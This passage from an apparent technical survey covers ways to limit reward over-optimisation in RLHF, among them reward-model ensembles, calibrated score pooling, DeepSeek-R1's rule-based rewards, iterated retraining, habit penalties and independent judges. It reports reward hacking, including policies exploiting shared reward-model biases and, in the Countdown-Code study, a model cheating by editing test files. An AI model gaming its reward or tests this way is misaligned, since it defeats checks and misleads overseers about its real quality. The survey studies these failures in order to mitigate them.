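| Nonsense that fools one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Nonsense that fools all five | 10 from each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The mean ranks the first kind of nonsense above the good answer, while the two cautious rules do not. None of the rules helps when all five models are wrong together.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in the gold-and-proxy design, steering a 1.4-billion-parameter model with five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% when labels were exact and by up to about 75% when 25% of labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but neither cautious rule did. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation,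 and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its final gold score.

Running five reward models takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, in which one reward model has three output layers that each produce a score. It reached about the same gold scores as three separate models when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters.

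Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using the mean. They prove that, for the tilted distribution, steering by the average of m reward models approaches the result of steering by the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many models. The theorem assumes that all scores are bounded, the models are independent draws from the same distribution, and their errors average out to zero for every response.

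The last assumption is the doubtful one. Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different seeds all learn from the same labellers' mistakes, so their average approaches what that training procedure typically produces, which may be wrong. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation only to 0.77, and averaging more cannot bring it below 0.71. The team leaves systematic errors to future work.

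### Ensembles on human labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles with preference labels from people, so their results show whether Coste and colleagues' success extends to such labels. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

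The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining chose different ones more than half the time. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models were used to choose summaries by best-of-n, the win rate against the unsteered model was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble, as judged by a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data.

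The team also had to make the reward models' scores comparable before combining them. The zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary, so one model may score every response to a prompt 3 points higher than another, and the lowest score would then always come from the same model. To prevent this, the team added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

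Ensembles did not stop exploitation when all members shared a weakness. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after steering with an ensemble, roughly half were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning near the training data, but far from it, all members can extrapolate the same pattern incorrectly.

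Eisenstein and colleagues are more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate over-optimisation. The labels may be part of the reason, since human raters can share a preference for longer answers, which independent label noise doesn't reproduce. But the two studies also used different models, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence, so it isn't certain that the labels explain the whole difference.

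### Pooling scores with calibrated weights

An average gives every score the same weight, even if one is much more reliable. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* proposes learning the weights from a small set of examples with known answers. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. Its target distribution is

π(y | x) ∝ exp(ω₁s₁(x, y) + … + ωₘsₘ(x, y))

where each sᵢ is either a reward model's score or the log-probability that some language model gives to the response. The algorithm adjusts the weights ω to maximise average true reward on the calibration examples, then fixes them. A weight can be negative, so a score that is reliably wrong becomes evidence against a response. The paper describes HedgeTune as essentially the special case with one reward, whose weight can't be negative, and a fixed weight on the base model.

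The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with pictures. An open 7-billion-parameter model answered 63.4% correctly when it sampled its answers at random, and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. The researchers paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set, and calibrated the weights on 200 questions. SLOP relied mostly on the reward when it was accurate. When the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the reward's weight became negative and results on 4,041 other questions improved again.

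In the second experiment, four small language models took turns writing solutions to GSM8K problems, and all four scored one another's solutions. Calibrated pooling usually beat best-of-n and improved more steadily as the number of samples grew. Much of this advantage came from identifying the strongest model. When Gemma 3 1B wrote the solutions, its own score got a weight of about zero, and the score from Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four, got a weight of 33.9. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the solutions, all the methods were within a few points of one another.

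Neither experiment used a reward model trained on preferences. The researchers chose the artificial reward's error rate, and the calibration and test questions came from the same benchmark. Two hundred examples may be enough to find a few weights for ordinary responses, but they are unlikely to contain a rare exploit.

### Rules first, preference rewards briefly

Developers can avoid many of these problems by using a learned reward only where they have no rule for scoring the output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model with about 660 billion parameters. The company used rules to reward correct final answers, programs that passed tests and the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

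DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either to score finished answers or to score individual steps. It had observed that such models were susceptible to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have required a lot of computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek did not publish a comparison of learned and hand-written rewards on the same reasoning tasks, so this is a report of its experience, not a controlled result.

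Rule-based rewards were not enough for the general-purpose model, R1, because users also ask for things like help with writing. Its last training stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The published curve shows that the model lost an ability the reward did not measure, but not whether its answers also became less helpful.

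During the last training stage of the final R1, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat responses, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. This stage used both kinds of reward, so it's unclear how much the preference rewards contributed. The safe number of steps depends on the reward model, the size of each update and the policy, so 400 is not a general limit. Hybrid verifiers extend rules to answers that a simple program can't compare, but they carry the risks described earlier.

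Rules can also protect against a known exploit when a full check of quality would take too many resources. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could cheat by changing a test file or by relaxing a condition in its solution file. A simple file comparison detected both. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each detected case, the true reward recovered and kept improving. This works because every way of cheating in that task visibly changes a file.

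### Updating the reward during training

As steering changes a model's responses, developers can collect new comparisons of them and train the reward model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a steered model of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. Each of four rounds had three steps:

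1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them.
2. The team trained a new reward model.
3. They trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, and the gold score rose. For most versions the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was most robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

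Pooling the comparisons may help partly because it gives the reward model more of them. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Testing the pooled model against one trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's responses would show how much of the gain came from labelling the steered model's text. Ziegler and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters with human labels, since their labellers preferred the summarisation model trained on continually updated labels.

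Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, update the reward without retraining it. Their method, Dynalize, has a strong language model read 32 recent responses and their scores every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes at most one new habit each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the training reward becomes

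reward = learned score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the response

When a habit disappears from the sampled responses, so does its penalty.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter open model as a counsellor and as a story writer, for 200 steps each. The reward models had learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists and from people's preferences between stories. An external benchmark for each task stood in for true quality:

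| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Using the reward model alone led to a higher final learned score but a lower final benchmark score in both tasks. About 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic". Dynalize stopped the spread of "Okay" only once the list included a penalty that named it, so the method reacts to habits after they appear. It also relies on a language model to recognise bad habits, so it could miss a flaw that looks like a strength.

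Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. Training on the new reward model alone still led to reward hacking, and adding penalties still improved the results. Correcting the reward model's known mistakes evidently left others to exploit.

### Judges that took no part in steering

None of these measures is reliable enough to make checking unnecessary, and the check must not share the reward's mistakes. A different model may still share those mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues chose responses with one reward model and scored them with others, the models with the same pretraining as the first gave much higher scores than those with different pretraining. They also compared two judges of models trained by reinforcement learning. PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data used to train the rewards, revealed more over-optimisation than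 the larger T5 model, which had learned from that data.

Benchmarks can overlap with the reward in less obvious ways. DeepSeek created the preference labels for its helpfulness reward by prompting its own model with the judging format of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark of difficult user requests. R1's score on Arena-Hard then rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last training stage. A different model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the benchmark, and much of the gain may be real. But training and the benchmark used similar instructions for judging answers, so the result is weaker evidence of improvement than an equal gain on an unrelated test.

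Human raters are the most direct check on a learned preference reward, but a small comparison can detect only large changes. With 400 pairs of responses, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes nearly 10,000 pairs. Raters also need to see many responses from the same model together to notice repetition, such as a model that keeps writing stories about a galactic empire, each of which looks fine on its own.

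Human checks have the same weaknesses as human approval, so raters need enough time and a way to verify facts. Hidden tests avoid this problem where answers are checkable. Signals from inside the trained model, such as the self-internalisation gap, can show when to look more closely.

### Forecasting from base-model samples

Developers can use the covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues to do some of this checking before they steer at all. They score a sample of base-model responses, y₁ to yₙ, with both the learned reward r and an independent judge q, and then compute

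forecast gain = Σ wᵢ q(x, yᵢ) − average of q(x, yᵢ)

where wᵢ is the chance that the softer version of best-of-n would pick response i.

They can repeat this for as many values of λ as they like. If the forecast falls below a certain λ, steering that strongly is likely to lower quality in the judge's view. The same scores also give a forecast of how far the model will move:

KL divergence ≈ Σ wᵢ r(x, yᵢ)/λ − log(average of exp(r(x, yᵢ)/λ))

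Calculating both for a range of λ costs no additional sampling.

The team tested such forecasts only for the learned score, and it can take many more samples to warn of a fall in quality. If one response in a thousand is an exploit, a developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a rate of one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000. The judge must also recognise the exploit.

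The forecast describes ideal steering, which real methods may not achieve. For summaries and for safety, best-of-n came close to the forecast reward at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO gained much less reward at the same divergence, even after Monteiro Paes and colleagues searched extensively for good settings. A policy trained with either algorithm therefore produces a different mix of responses from the one assumed in the forecast, and its true quality could be better or worse than predicted.
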